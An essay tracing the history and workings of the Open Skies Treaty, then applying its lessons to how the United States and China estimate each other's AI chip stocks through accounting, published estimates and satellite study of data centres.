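On 12 May 1989, a few months after the Warsaw Pact published its force figures, President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, this time seeking to include the allies on both sides. According to Boulden, Bush needed a bold offer because many people thought Moscow was making all the creative proposals in arms control while Washington merely reacted. A commentator in the Soviet newspaper Pravda dismissed Bush's ideas as "offers from the past".

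By then American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for almost 29 years. Bush argued in a later speech that they did not provide constant coverage and that aircraft would help fill the gaps. Joe Clark, the Canadian foreign minister, wrote in the New York Times that only large countries had satellites, but that every country that signed an agreement on European forces needed to be able to judge for itself whether the others were keeping it.

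The Soviet government had already accepted some foreign inspection from the air. In Stockholm in 1986, the 23 members of the two alliances and 12 other European states agreed to let inspectors observe major military activities in Europe from the ground and from aircraft. The inspectors chose the route, and they and their hosts had to agree on the aircraft. In September 1989 Shevardnadze and the American secretary of state, James Baker, agreed in principle to Open Skies.

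### Ottawa, Budapest and Helsinki

NATO published its plan in December 1989, and foreign ministers from both alliances opened a conference in Ottawa on 12 February 1990. Canada and Hungary had planned to fly over each other's territory as a demonstration. Hungary could not make its flight straight away, and for a time it seemed the Soviet Union might fly on its behalf.

At Ottawa, the Warsaw Pact proposed that all participants use a common fleet of aircraft and send the images to a common processing centre. NATO would then have gained no advantage from its better cameras. Soviet officials may also have doubted that their allies would keep sharing intelligence with them, since communist governments had just fallen across Eastern Europe.

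| | NATO plan, December 1989 | Warsaw Pact position, early 1990 | Treaty, March 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Each country uses its own | A common fleet | The visitors' choice, unless the host supplies one |
| Images | Allies decide how to share them | A common centre, open to all parties | Visitor and host both get a set, and any party can obtain copies |
| Sensors | Some types banned, especially for signals intelligence | Fewer types than NATO wanted | Four types with limits on detail, and no signals intelligence |
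| Flights | Quotas | Fewer than NATO wanted | Quotas of up to 42 a year |

Soviet negotiators were more demanding than their allies. They insisted that foreigners fly over Soviet territory only in Soviet-supplied aircraft, and they refused to compromise on quotas when other Pact governments were ready to do so. In Budapest that spring they also asked that the agreement include foreign military bases, as Bulganin had in 1955. The delegates had hoped to finish by 12 May, the anniversary of Bush's speech, but the talks ended the day before without an agreement.

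Over the next two years the Warsaw Pact dissolved and the Soviet Union broke up. By the time Baker and 23 foreign ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had become separate countries, and Poland and Hungary were arranging their own flights over former allies.

Moscow probably accepted the treaty because the Soviet state had collapsed and the terms gave it much of what it had asked for. Several of its reasons for refusing Open Skies in 1955 had disappeared well before then. Satellites had already located the bases, Soviet leaders had lost much of their fear of inspectors, and both sides were destroying missiles under the INF Treaty, so Moscow could no longer complain of inspection without disarmament. But nearly all of this was already true in the spring of 1990, when Soviet negotiators were still refusing to let foreign aircraft in.

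### How many flights, and over whom

Eisenhower had offered as many flights as either side liked, but the treaty gives each party a passive quota, the number of observation flights it must accept each year. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), the quota is 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus, which chose to count as one party. Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine have 12 each. Smaller countries have between 2 and 7.

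The negotiators avoided the 1957 arguments over square kilometres and lines of longitude by using more than one measure to set flight quotas. According to the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's meetings in Vienna, the quotas reflect a country's area, population, and military, strategic and economic importance. Russia and Belarus together are nearly twice the size of the United States but have the same quota.

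A country's active quota, the number of flights it may make, can't exceed its passive quota, the number it must accept. Any two parties have the right to make the same number of flights over each other. No party may make more than half the flights that another must accept, which stops one country from using up another's quota. The United States could therefore never have made more than 21 of the 42 flights over Russia and Belarus.

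Governments divide the flights each year in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, where every party has a veto. The treaty contains the first distribution. The table summarises it for five of the parties and counts a flight shared by two countries as one for each.

| | Passive quota | Flights by others over its territory | Flights it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 4 | 9 |
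| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 28 | 26 |
| Ukraine | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Germany | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 3 | 4 |

Russia and Belarus could make almost as many flights as they had to accept. That balance was with a large group of countries combined, and it did not hold between Russia and the United States. The United States took eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which could have claimed eight in return but took only four. In 2005, Russia and Belarus asked for two.

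The German press agency dpa also noted that Moscow was more interested in watching Europe than America (Daily Sabah, 2020). That is roughly what one would expect if Russian officers could already learn a great deal about the United States from published sources, though the long journey must have discouraged them too.

The other 22 flights went over American allies, which partly met the old Soviet complaint about American bases abroad. Each party to the treaty must open all its sovereign territory, so a Russian crew flying over Germany or Italy could photograph the American bases there. The treaty did not cover American bases in Japan, because Japan did not sign it.

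### What the crews could photograph

A crew may observe any point in the host country. The host can object to a route on grounds of flight safety, but not because a site is secret. Even where a government has closed airspace for a dangerous activity such as artillery practice, it has to suspend the activity, coordinate with the flight, or suggest a different height, route or time that still lets the crew see the site. Inspection zones had failed in the 1950s partly because each side suspected the other of offering empty land, and opening the whole country removed that suspicion.

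The treaty limits the detail in the images instead. Ground resolution is the smallest gap between two objects at which an analyst can still tell them apart. A party may use four kinds of sensor:

- Photographic cameras, with a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres.
- Video cameras, with the same limit.
- Infrared scanners, which detect heat, with a limit of 50 centimetres.
- Sideways-looking radar, which works at night and through cloud, with a limit of 3 metres.

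The treaty limits cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, which lets an analyst tell a tank from a lorry. This is about six times finer than the best Corona satellite cameras, which could resolve about six feet. Crews comply with the limit by flying high enough. For example, a camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres would resolve about 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres, so the crew may not use it below 2,000 metres.

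The treaty allows only types of sensor that all parties can buy. In 1957 NATO's officers had counted on their superior cameras, and this rule removed most of that advantage. The treaty also bans equipment for collecting radio and radar signals. Soviet officers would have welcomed this ban, because the Genetrix balloons had helped the Americans locate their radars. Lens covers that can be removed only from outside the aircraft stop the crew from taking pictures on the way to and from the agreed route.

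Before a country uses a new type of aircraft or sensor, the other parties can send experts to help certify that it stays within the limits. If they later suspect that a sensor no longer matches the one they certified, its owner has to correct any fault and, on request, demonstrate the equipment in flight.

Under the treaty, a host that still distrusts a foreign aircraft can insist on supplying its own. This gave the Soviet negotiators of 1990 much of what they wanted. In a sense it also satisfied those of 1958, who had suggested that each side photograph its own territory with foreigners on board. But the treaty also protects the visitors, who choose the route, inspect the sensors before take-off and have their own people on board. After a phase-in period of about three years, a host that supplied the aircraft had to fit all four kinds of sensor at the best resolution allowed, unless the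 visitors agreed to less.

American officials knew that the flights would expose some of their own secrets. In 1996 the Federation of American Scientists warned that crews might photograph outdoor tests of aircraft, ships and tanks, and that a skilled analyst could learn about a factory's processes from its ventilation, power supply and cooling ponds. The usual remedy was to cover the object or move it indoors. The Defense Department built an automatic system to warn sites that a flight was coming.

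### One flight from notice to shared image

Suppose that Norway wants to photograph naval bases on Russia's Kola Peninsula and rents a Swedish aircraft to do it. While Russia was a party, the flight would have gone as follows:

1. At least 72 hours before arriving, Norway notifies Russia and all the other parties. It gives the airport, the aircraft, the approximate length of the flight, and the names and passport numbers of everyone coming. It does not have to give the route.
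2. Russia replies within 24 hours and decides whether to supply the aircraft. In this case it lets the Swedish one come.
3. When the Norwegians land, Russian inspectors check that the covers are still over the lenses. They can then examine the aircraft and its sensors, but must finish at least four hours before the observation flight.
4. The Norwegians hand over their exact route at least 24 hours before take-off. Russia has four hours to accept it or propose changes. If the two sides can't agree within eight hours, Norway can cancel without losing a flight from its quota.
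5. The crew flies the route with Russian monitors on board. Without Russian permission, it may not circle over a site or pass over the same point twice. It must finish within 96 hours of arriving in Russia.
6. Both sides watch as the crew seals the film in containers. If technicians in Norway develop it, they have ten days from the aircraft's departure, and Russian officials can watch them. Norway keeps the original negative and Russia can take a copy.
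7. Within seven days of leaving, Norway sends all the parties a report of the flight, signed by both countries. Turkey, for example, can then ask Norway for copies of any of the pictures.

A Russian commander would know three days ahead that an aircraft was coming, but might learn its route only a day ahead. A day is enough time to move a missile launcher into a shed, but not to hide a runway.

The procedure was too slow to serve Eisenhower's main purpose, which was to give warning of a sudden attack. It could take 18 days from the first notice until technicians finished developing the film. The flights were better suited to detecting slower changes, such as a new base or a build-up of troops over several weeks.

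The rules also dealt with Senator Knowland's fear of a bombing raid disguised as inspection. The aircraft are unarmed, the host can inspect them, and no country has to accept more than one flight at a time.

The treaty lets every party obtain copies of the pictures, instead of creating the common processing centre that the Warsaw Pact had wanted. These copies matter most to small countries. According to the OSCE, the great majority of parties have no suitable equipment of their own, but they can borrow an aircraft, share a flight or ask for another country's pictures. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision No. 14/04/rev.1 To The Treaty On Open Skies* allotted Germany three flights over Russia and Belarus for 2005, one to be shared with France and another with Spain and Latvia.

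Aviation Week's *Open Skies Over Benelux And Germany* describes a Russian visit that crossed three countries. An Antonov arrived at a military airport in Brussels on 16 March. Local officials checked the flight plan and cleared it with Belgian, Dutch and German air traffic control before the crew flew over the Netherlands to Ingolstadt in Bavaria the next day. The crew went on to Cologne, returned to Brussels and left on 21 March. The local officials had rehearsed three weeks earlier with American and British crews.

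### Flights and disputes after 2002

The treaty could take effect only after every party with a quota of eight or more had ratified it, which gave Russia and Belarus a veto. They did not finish ratifying until 2001, and the treaty came into force on 1 January 2002. Formal flights began that August.

Crews made 67 flights in the first treaty year and 74 in 2004. According to the U.S. Department of State's *1,000 Observation Flights Under the Treaty on Open Skies* (2013), the total reached 1,000 by September 2013. That averages about 90 a year, while the original treaty's passive quotas total 225. NATO members do not use their quotas to fly over one another, so a large part of that allowance was never likely to be used.

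After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine and Western governments used Open Skies flights to look for Russian forces near the Ukrainian border. In December 2018, shortly after Russian ships fired on and captured three Ukrainian naval vessels, an American aircraft flew over Ukraine at its government's request. It carried observers from Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Romania. The Pentagon presented this flight, which was outside the treaty's quotas, as a sign of support for Ukraine, and the political message probably mattered more than the photographs. Ukraine later opposed an American withdrawal from the treaty because it feared that Russia would restrict flights further and leave Ukraine with less information about Russian troop movements.

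One of two long-running disputes with Russia concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights there to 500 kilometres, arguing that long flights back and forth disrupted air traffic in such a small area. The treaty contains no separate limit for Kaliningrad, and allows flights of 5,000 kilometres or more from each of the four Russian airfields it lists. The region is about 200 kilometres long, so a crew could still cross it twice within the Russian limit, but could not examine all of it closely in one flight.

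The other dispute was about the border with Georgia. Under the treaty, flights must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any country that is not a party. In 2008 Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states. It then kept flights ten kilometres away from their borders because neither had joined the treaty. Most other governments consider both regions part of Georgia, which is a party, so in their view the rule did not apply. If they had accepted the restriction, they would have seemed to accept that the regions were independent.

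This dispute eventually stopped quota flights everywhere. According to BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, Georgia refused to approve any distribution of flights for 2018 that let Russia fly over its territory. In such a deadlock, the treaty leaves the previous year's distribution unchanged for the country concerned, but the flights stopped anyway. The commission agreed on a slightly different distribution in October 2018, in time for flights to resume in 2019.

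In February 2016 Russia's defence ministry also complained that Turkey had refused a flight near the Syrian border and over NATO air bases. In September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian crew fly over a large military exercise.

### Why the United States and Russia left

President Donald Trump announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would withdraw. The exit took effect on 22 November, after the six months' notice that the treaty requires. *The Open Skies Treaty* (The Moscow Times, 2021) reports that his administration accused the Kremlin of having "weaponized" the treaty to target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, and of preventing American flights over Kaliningrad. The second accusation was overstated, because Russia had limited the distance of flights over Kaliningrad rather than prohibiting them.

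American allies agreed that Russia was breaking the rules. The day after Trump's announcement, NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said that Russia had improperly restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia for many years, according to The Express Tribune (2020). But he wanted to persuade Russia to comply, and most European governments wanted the United States to stay in the treaty.

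The Russian government then worried about its position in a treaty without the United States. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that on 12 November 2020 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, asked the remaining parties to promise in writing that they would not give the United States any images of Russia and that they would allow Russian flights over all their territory, including American bases. President Vladimir Putin said in December that Russia could not let NATO members fly over it and "make everything available to our US partners".

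On 22 December Russia demanded that the others accept its terms in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European governments rejected the deadline but said they were willing to keep talking in the commission. Russia began its own withdrawal two weeks later.

As a candidate, Joe Biden had criticised Trump's decision to withdraw, and Russian officials said they might reconsider their own withdrawal if he brought the United States back. To rejoin, he would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a legally doubtful way around it. The State Department told allies in March 2021 that rejoining a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message", and the Air Force put its two observation aircraft in storage. Washington gave Moscow its final refusal on 27 May. Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia left on 18 December 2021, about two months before it invaded Ukraine.

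Rammer (2021), in *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*, quotes the Russian explanation that the American exit had "seriously upset the balance of interests". The argument has some force. In the first distribution of flights, Russia and Belarus accepted more than any other party and were allowed four over the United States in return. Without the United States in the treaty, they would still have had to open all their territory to its allies, any of which could have passed the pictures on to it.

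But American satellites were already photographing Russia, so leaked pictures would have done it little harm. Leaving also ended Russia's flights over Europe, its main use of the treaty. Its leaders may have been less willing to be observed in 2021 because they were moving troops towards Ukraine.

### Whether satellites had made the flights redundant

American critics of the treaty argued that satellites already gave Washington better pictures, and for photographs of Russia they were largely right. Satellites do not need the consent of the country they photograph, and the treaty's limits on resolution do not apply to them. By 2020 anyone could buy satellite pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. With the infrared and radar sensors that the treaty allowed, the aircraft might have kept an advantage at night or through cloud, but Graef notes that only ordinary and video cameras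 were in use.

The allies replied that they were not in the same position. Richter (2020) argues in *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* that national satellites cannot replace the flights because only a few countries have them. Two researchers in Hamburg, cited by The Moscow Times, also thought that American allies in Europe would lose a good deal. They valued having people from both countries in the same aircraft. Joe Clark made this argument in 1989, and it's a good reason for Europeans to have wanted the flights. It shows that much of the harm from an American withdrawal would fall on other countries, but not that the Americans needed the flights.

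Washington promised to share some of its intelligence to make up for the loss, but American officials would decide what to share. Under Open Skies, a small country could choose what to photograph. The host country also had a copy of the film and had signed a report of the flight, so it could hardly claim later that the picture was fake.

Commercial satellites weakened the allies' case soon afterwards. In the winter of 2021–22, newspapers around the world printed satellite photographs of Russian troops and vehicles gathering near Ukraine. European governments could see those troops even though they no longer had the right to fly over them. The weakness of commercial pictures is that a company can decide what to photograph and whom to sell to, and its government can restrict the company.

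The charge of espionage is harder to judge. Russian crews did collect intelligence, since that is the purpose of observation flights. Pictures of ports and power stations would help anyone choosing targets, as Molotov had pointed out for the Soviet side in 1955. Some Americans were especially worried about new Russian digital cameras. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, answers that the change from film to digital added no new capabilities and that all the parties had to certify the equipment.

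The two American complaints are also hard to reconcile. If satellite pictures were good enough and easy enough to get that the United States didn't need the flights, Russia could not have gained much from a few flights a year over American cities that anyone could study in commercial images. Russian military satellites were probably worse than American ones, so the flights may have been worth somewhat more to Moscow. But the United States could get a copy of everything a Russian crew photographed, which it could not do with a Russian spy satellite, and so learn which sites interested Russia.

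### The treaty in 2025 and 2026

The two withdrawals removed most of the area the treaty had covered. The German government had stressed in its ratification bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 24. März 1992* (1993), that the treaty extended beyond Europe to all of Russia and North America. According to Graef, almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and Canada had made more than half of its flights there.

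The remaining parties could not agree on how to distribute flights for 2022. Some applied to fly over Russia, which refused because it was about to leave the treaty. The parties were also short of aircraft. At the end of 2021 only eight countries had certified aircraft with sensors, Bulgaria had stopped flying its own, and Canada and France shared a single set of cameras. Sweden was about to stop renting out its aircraft. Some experts suggested using the flights to monitor the environment or help after disasters. In July 2021 Germany's new Open Skies aircraft, an Airbus A319, photographed the floods in the west of the country.

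Flights continued in 2025. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, Germany took part in 12 multinational observation and training flights that year and lent its Airbus to allies and partners for their own flights. The commission met in April, July and October. The parties also held their fifth review conference in October in Vienna, where Germany said it wanted to strengthen and further develop the treaty.

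A short search turned up no published count of flights for 2026. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* still lists 32 parties, including Ukraine and Belarus, from which Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

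## What the United States and China can see of each other's AI chips

An Open Skies camera could distinguish a tank from a lorry, but it could not have counted AI chips, which fit in a suitcase and are used indoors. Analysts must estimate how many a country has from other evidence, such as company accounts, component shipments and the cooling towers on data-centre roofs.

### The accounting equation

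Chip accounting uses the same sum that a shopkeeper uses to check the shelves:

present stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − losses

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips. It makes 300,000, imports 200,000 and exports 50,000. Its data centres retire 80,000 old chips, and another 20,000 burn out or go missing. It ends the year with 1,350,000. Smuggling can make two countries' totals wrong at once. If smugglers move 10,000 chips from the United States to China and nobody notices, the American total will be 10,000 too high and the Chinese total 10,000 too low.

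Raw counts can also mislead, because some chips are much more powerful than others. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But the Chinese total included 2.69 million chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls, about 1.9 million of them H20s and B20s. An H20 has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Analysts therefore usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, counts as about 0.76 of an H100.

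The conversion depends on what kind of arithmetic the chips are doing, so any treaty would have to settle on one measure. Nvidia's newer B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s when both work with 8-bit numbers. A measure that also credits the B300's ability to work with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, puts it at about 3.8. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favours export controls, used the second measure in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Six weeks later, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compared the two and estimated that, if no American chips reached China, the United States would gain between 21 and 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026, depending on the measure.

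### What China can learn about American chips

A Chinese analyst could start with Nvidia's published accounts, as IFP did in October 2025. Its estimate of American production went through four steps:

1. Nvidia had reported its sales for the first half of its financial year. Together with analysts' forecasts, these implied about $154.7 billion of data-centre chip revenue for the full year.
2. About 80 per cent of the chips were reportedly Blackwells, the generation that includes the B300, and most of the rest were H100s. At an average Blackwell price of $45,796, the revenue implied about 2.97 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s.
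3. Converted by performance, these came to 2.31 million B300-equivalents.
4. Nvidia used 63 per cent of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all American-designed AI chips. Dividing by 0.63 gave 3.67 million B300-equivalents for all American companies in 2025.

For 2026, IFP assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold. This gave 4.34 million B300-equivalents for Nvidia and 6.89 million for American companies as a whole.

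The last step is the weakest because Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out, which leaves few sales to look up. IFP inferred 2.55 million of the 2026 total from packaging alone. If Nvidia's share were 60 per cent instead of 63, the total would rise by about 340,000, more than twice IFP's highest estimate of Huawei's total output that year.

Estimates of Nvidia's output have also changed. In December 2025 IFP put the year's output of H100s and similar chips at 160,000, down from 743,000 in October, partly because it now counted 460,000 H20s separately. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that Nvidia would produce 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. IFP's forecast from eleven months earlier comes to about 16.4 million on the same scale, so Epoch AI's estimate was 40 per cent higher. Epoch AI warns that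 all its sales figures are estimates because companies do not consistently disclose exact numbers, though Nvidia has disclosed the most.

The other figures in the calculation are harder to find. Most American-designed chips are fabricated in Taiwan, and many go to other countries. IFP assumed that American buyers would get 75 per cent of those not sold to China. If the true share were 70 per cent, the American total would fall by about another 340,000.

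Outsiders can count the chips at some named sites. In June 2025 Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s, according to IFP. Epoch AI publishes estimates for the world's largest AI data centres, based on satellite images and permits. But no public register lists the location of every chip, and the US government does not publish an inventory of its classified systems. A Chinese official can therefore learn from public sources roughly how many chips the United States has, but not the exact number or where they all are.

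### What the United States can learn about Chinese chips

In 2026 an American newsletter on Chinese technology tried to fill in the terms for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these results, in H100-equivalents:

| Source of computing power | Middle estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
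| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies needed to train and run their models. He reached nearly the same total without seeing the first estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that some of it may be luck. ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within an order of magnitude, and it did not subtract chips that had worn out.

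Legal imports are the best-known part of China's AI chip supply because the sellers, mainly Nvidia and AMD, are American companies that publish accounts. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit up to a million of them. An H200 has the same arithmetic power as an H100, so these sales could more than triple China's legal imports. American officials would at least know about each sale, because it would need a licence.

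Smuggled chips leave much less evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, a ChinaTalk simulation gave a middle estimate of 240,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate rose 30 per cent, to 312,000, after news of a criminal case alleging that executives at the server maker Supermicro schemed to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Nobody knows how many other cases investigators have missed.

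The largest term covers chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet. Many are in South-East Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say, so some of the uncertainty about China's computing power comes from American companies' secrecy. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

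Negotiators would have to decide which country's total each chip counts toward. A chip in Johor used by a Chinese company would count toward Malaysia's total by location, China's by user, and perhaps America's by owner. If negotiators counted only by location, the company could rent more chips abroad and still comply with a limit on China's total.

China also has a stock of parts. An AI chip combines one or more processor dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the data. Huawei reportedly obtained 2.9 million processor dies illicitly from TSMC through 2024, according to IFP. Chinese firms also bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI found signs of this in its data on memory supply, where about 38 per cent of the memory in the last quarter of 2024 went to buyers that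 Epoch could not identify with its model. If an agreement counted only finished chips, a government could store the parts and assemble them later.

The Chinese government publishes its own totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official figure for June 2025 as 788 exaFLOPS, or 788 billion billion operations a second, using 16-bit numbers. That equals about 800,000 H100s. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of the year. If the speech used the same measure, that would be about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million implied by ChinaTalk's first three rows. But a forecast quoted by Tao had put the year-end figure at only 1,037 exaFLOPS, so officials may have changed what they were counting, which outsiders cannot determine without a breakdown by chip or site.

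### The argument over Huawei's output

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, and analysts have disagreed about its production for years. IFP collected five estimates of its 2025 output, from the US Commerce Department, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the research firms Bernstein and SemiAnalysis. They ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents. The highest, from SemiAnalysis, was about 50 per cent above Bloomberg's. The table adds the forecasts for 2026 and a newer estimate from Epoch AI, converted to the same unit.

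| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the five | 40,000 | |
| Bloomberg | 95,000 | 160,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 146,000 | 62,000 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | (800,000 chips, not converted) | about 232,000 |

Bloomberg expected Huawei's production to rise by two-thirds in 2026, while SemiAnalysis expected bottlenecks to cut it by more than half. Epoch AI's middle estimate is well above both, at 1.5 million chips with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, but is still less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap in computing power at roughly 25 times.

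Analysts cannot work out how many AI chips Huawei can make from its suppliers' capacity alone. SemiAnalysis conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's processors, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. (A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into many dies.) In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire says an analyst would also need to know what share of dies work, what share of those survive packaging, and what share of capacity goes to AI chips instead of smartphones. He tries a generous set of guesses, 30, 75 and 50 per cent, and a harsher one, 10, 50 and 25 per cent. Multiplying the guesses in each set gives the share of possible output that becomes usable AI chips, which is 11.25 per cent for the first set and 1.25 per cent for the second, a ninefold difference for the same number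 of wafers.

The estimates also count different things. Bloomberg's projections, as reported in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, included dies that Huawei already had in inventory, so they counted some existing stock as new production. IFP noted in October 2025 that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Analysts were modelling what Chinese factories could make, without direct proof that those factories had made any AI chips for Huawei in volume.

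Epoch AI tried to avoid the problem by following the memory, which it considers Huawei's main bottleneck. It divided the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026 by source of memory:

- 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory that the Chinese company CXMT already makes in quantity.
- 430,000 would use what remained of the foreign stockpile, plus memory smuggled in during 2025.
- 240,000 would use high-bandwidth memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC.
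- 80,000 would use other smuggled memory.

This is the most detailed public account, and its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the estimate depends on Huawei meeting its plan. Epoch AI took the figure of 750,000 from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's own production target.

Many of the people making these estimates have an interest in the result. McGuire complained that American companies had an incentive to exaggerate how good Chinese chips were, because officials were more willing to approve exports of chips only slightly better than what China could make. IFP and McGuire want strict export controls and argue that China is far behind. CSIS argues that the Chinese government has its own reasons to keep foreigners uncertain, since a weaker power can gain by hiding both its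 strengths and its weaknesses. Sergei Khrushchev said much the same about his father's bombers.

The Commerce Department's public figure deserves particular caution. Officials said in 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year, and McGuire thought the government probably had good reasons for the number. Epoch AI's later estimate was four times higher. If the officials meant only what Chinese factories could produce, foreign dies may explain some of the difference. But a government that relied on the lower number would still have greatly underestimated how many chips Huawei could make.

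### Counting cooling towers at Horinger

A data centre is easier to observe than a chip factory because its computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which must be removed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used this fact to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI.

Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite pictures of the campus, where builders had cleared villages to make room for three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the northern group, one building had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour had no visible cooling at all, so these two probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two groups had roofs crowded with cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye estimated from the type, size and number of the cooling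 units that these four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

The researchers then had to decide whether the buildings were running. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured ghost images around the fans, because the blades had moved while the satellite was recording. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which dates each observation, also mentions cars parked outside one building. By August 2026 three buildings seemed to be working. The fourth looked finished but idle, and the researchers guessed that it would start by December, partly from a local government notice of its completion in September.

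Satellites could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held the mix of chips Huawei was estimated to have been selling about four months before it opened. They also assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

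Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Even the study's highest estimate would leave it far behind. The study is much less precise as a count of chips, since the top of its range is almost four times the bottom. It also can't independently check Huawei's production, because it uses the sales estimates to decide which chips are there. If Huawei had sold twice as many chips as analysts think and put the extra ones in other buildings, Horinger would look the same.

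Those other buildings are the larger problem, because the campus holds less than 5 per cent of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed the campus, so most of the country's chips must be in smaller or less conspicuous places. CSIS suggests, without giving an example, that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where heavy electricity use would attract little attention. Chips in storage would be even easier to hide, because they give off no heat.

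### When a counting error matters

IFP estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. The difference of 98,000 is larger than the low estimate itself, but only about 1.4 per cent of IFP's American figure of 6.89 million. An error of 2 per cent in the American figure would be about 138,000, which is more than that difference, and the estimate for Nvidia has already changed by much more than 2 per cent.

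The argument over Huawei therefore does not affect which country gets more new computing power. IFP assumes that other Chinese companies add half as much as Huawei, and that American buyers get three-quarters of American output. With no smuggling, the United States would then gain about 56 times as much as China on the lowest estimate for Huawei and 22 times as much on the highest. Smuggling makes more difference. If smugglers take the same share of American chips as they did in 2024, IFP's middle estimate of the American advantage falls from 31 times to between 11 and 12 times.

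Undetected chips would matter much more under a treaty that required deep cuts. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 chips and agrees to destroy 90 per cent of them, but inspectors never learn about 50,000. They count 950,000 and watch the country destroy 855,000, which leaves 95,000 declared chips and 50,000 hidden ones. The total of 145,000 is 14.5 per cent of the original stock, rather than the 10 per cent the treaty was supposed to leave.

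If *c* is the share the country must destroy and *u* is the share inspectors miss, the share that survives is 1 − *c* + *u* × *c*. The table shows the result when inspectors miss 5 per cent.

| Required cut | Share meant to remain | Share that remains | Excess over the intended number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
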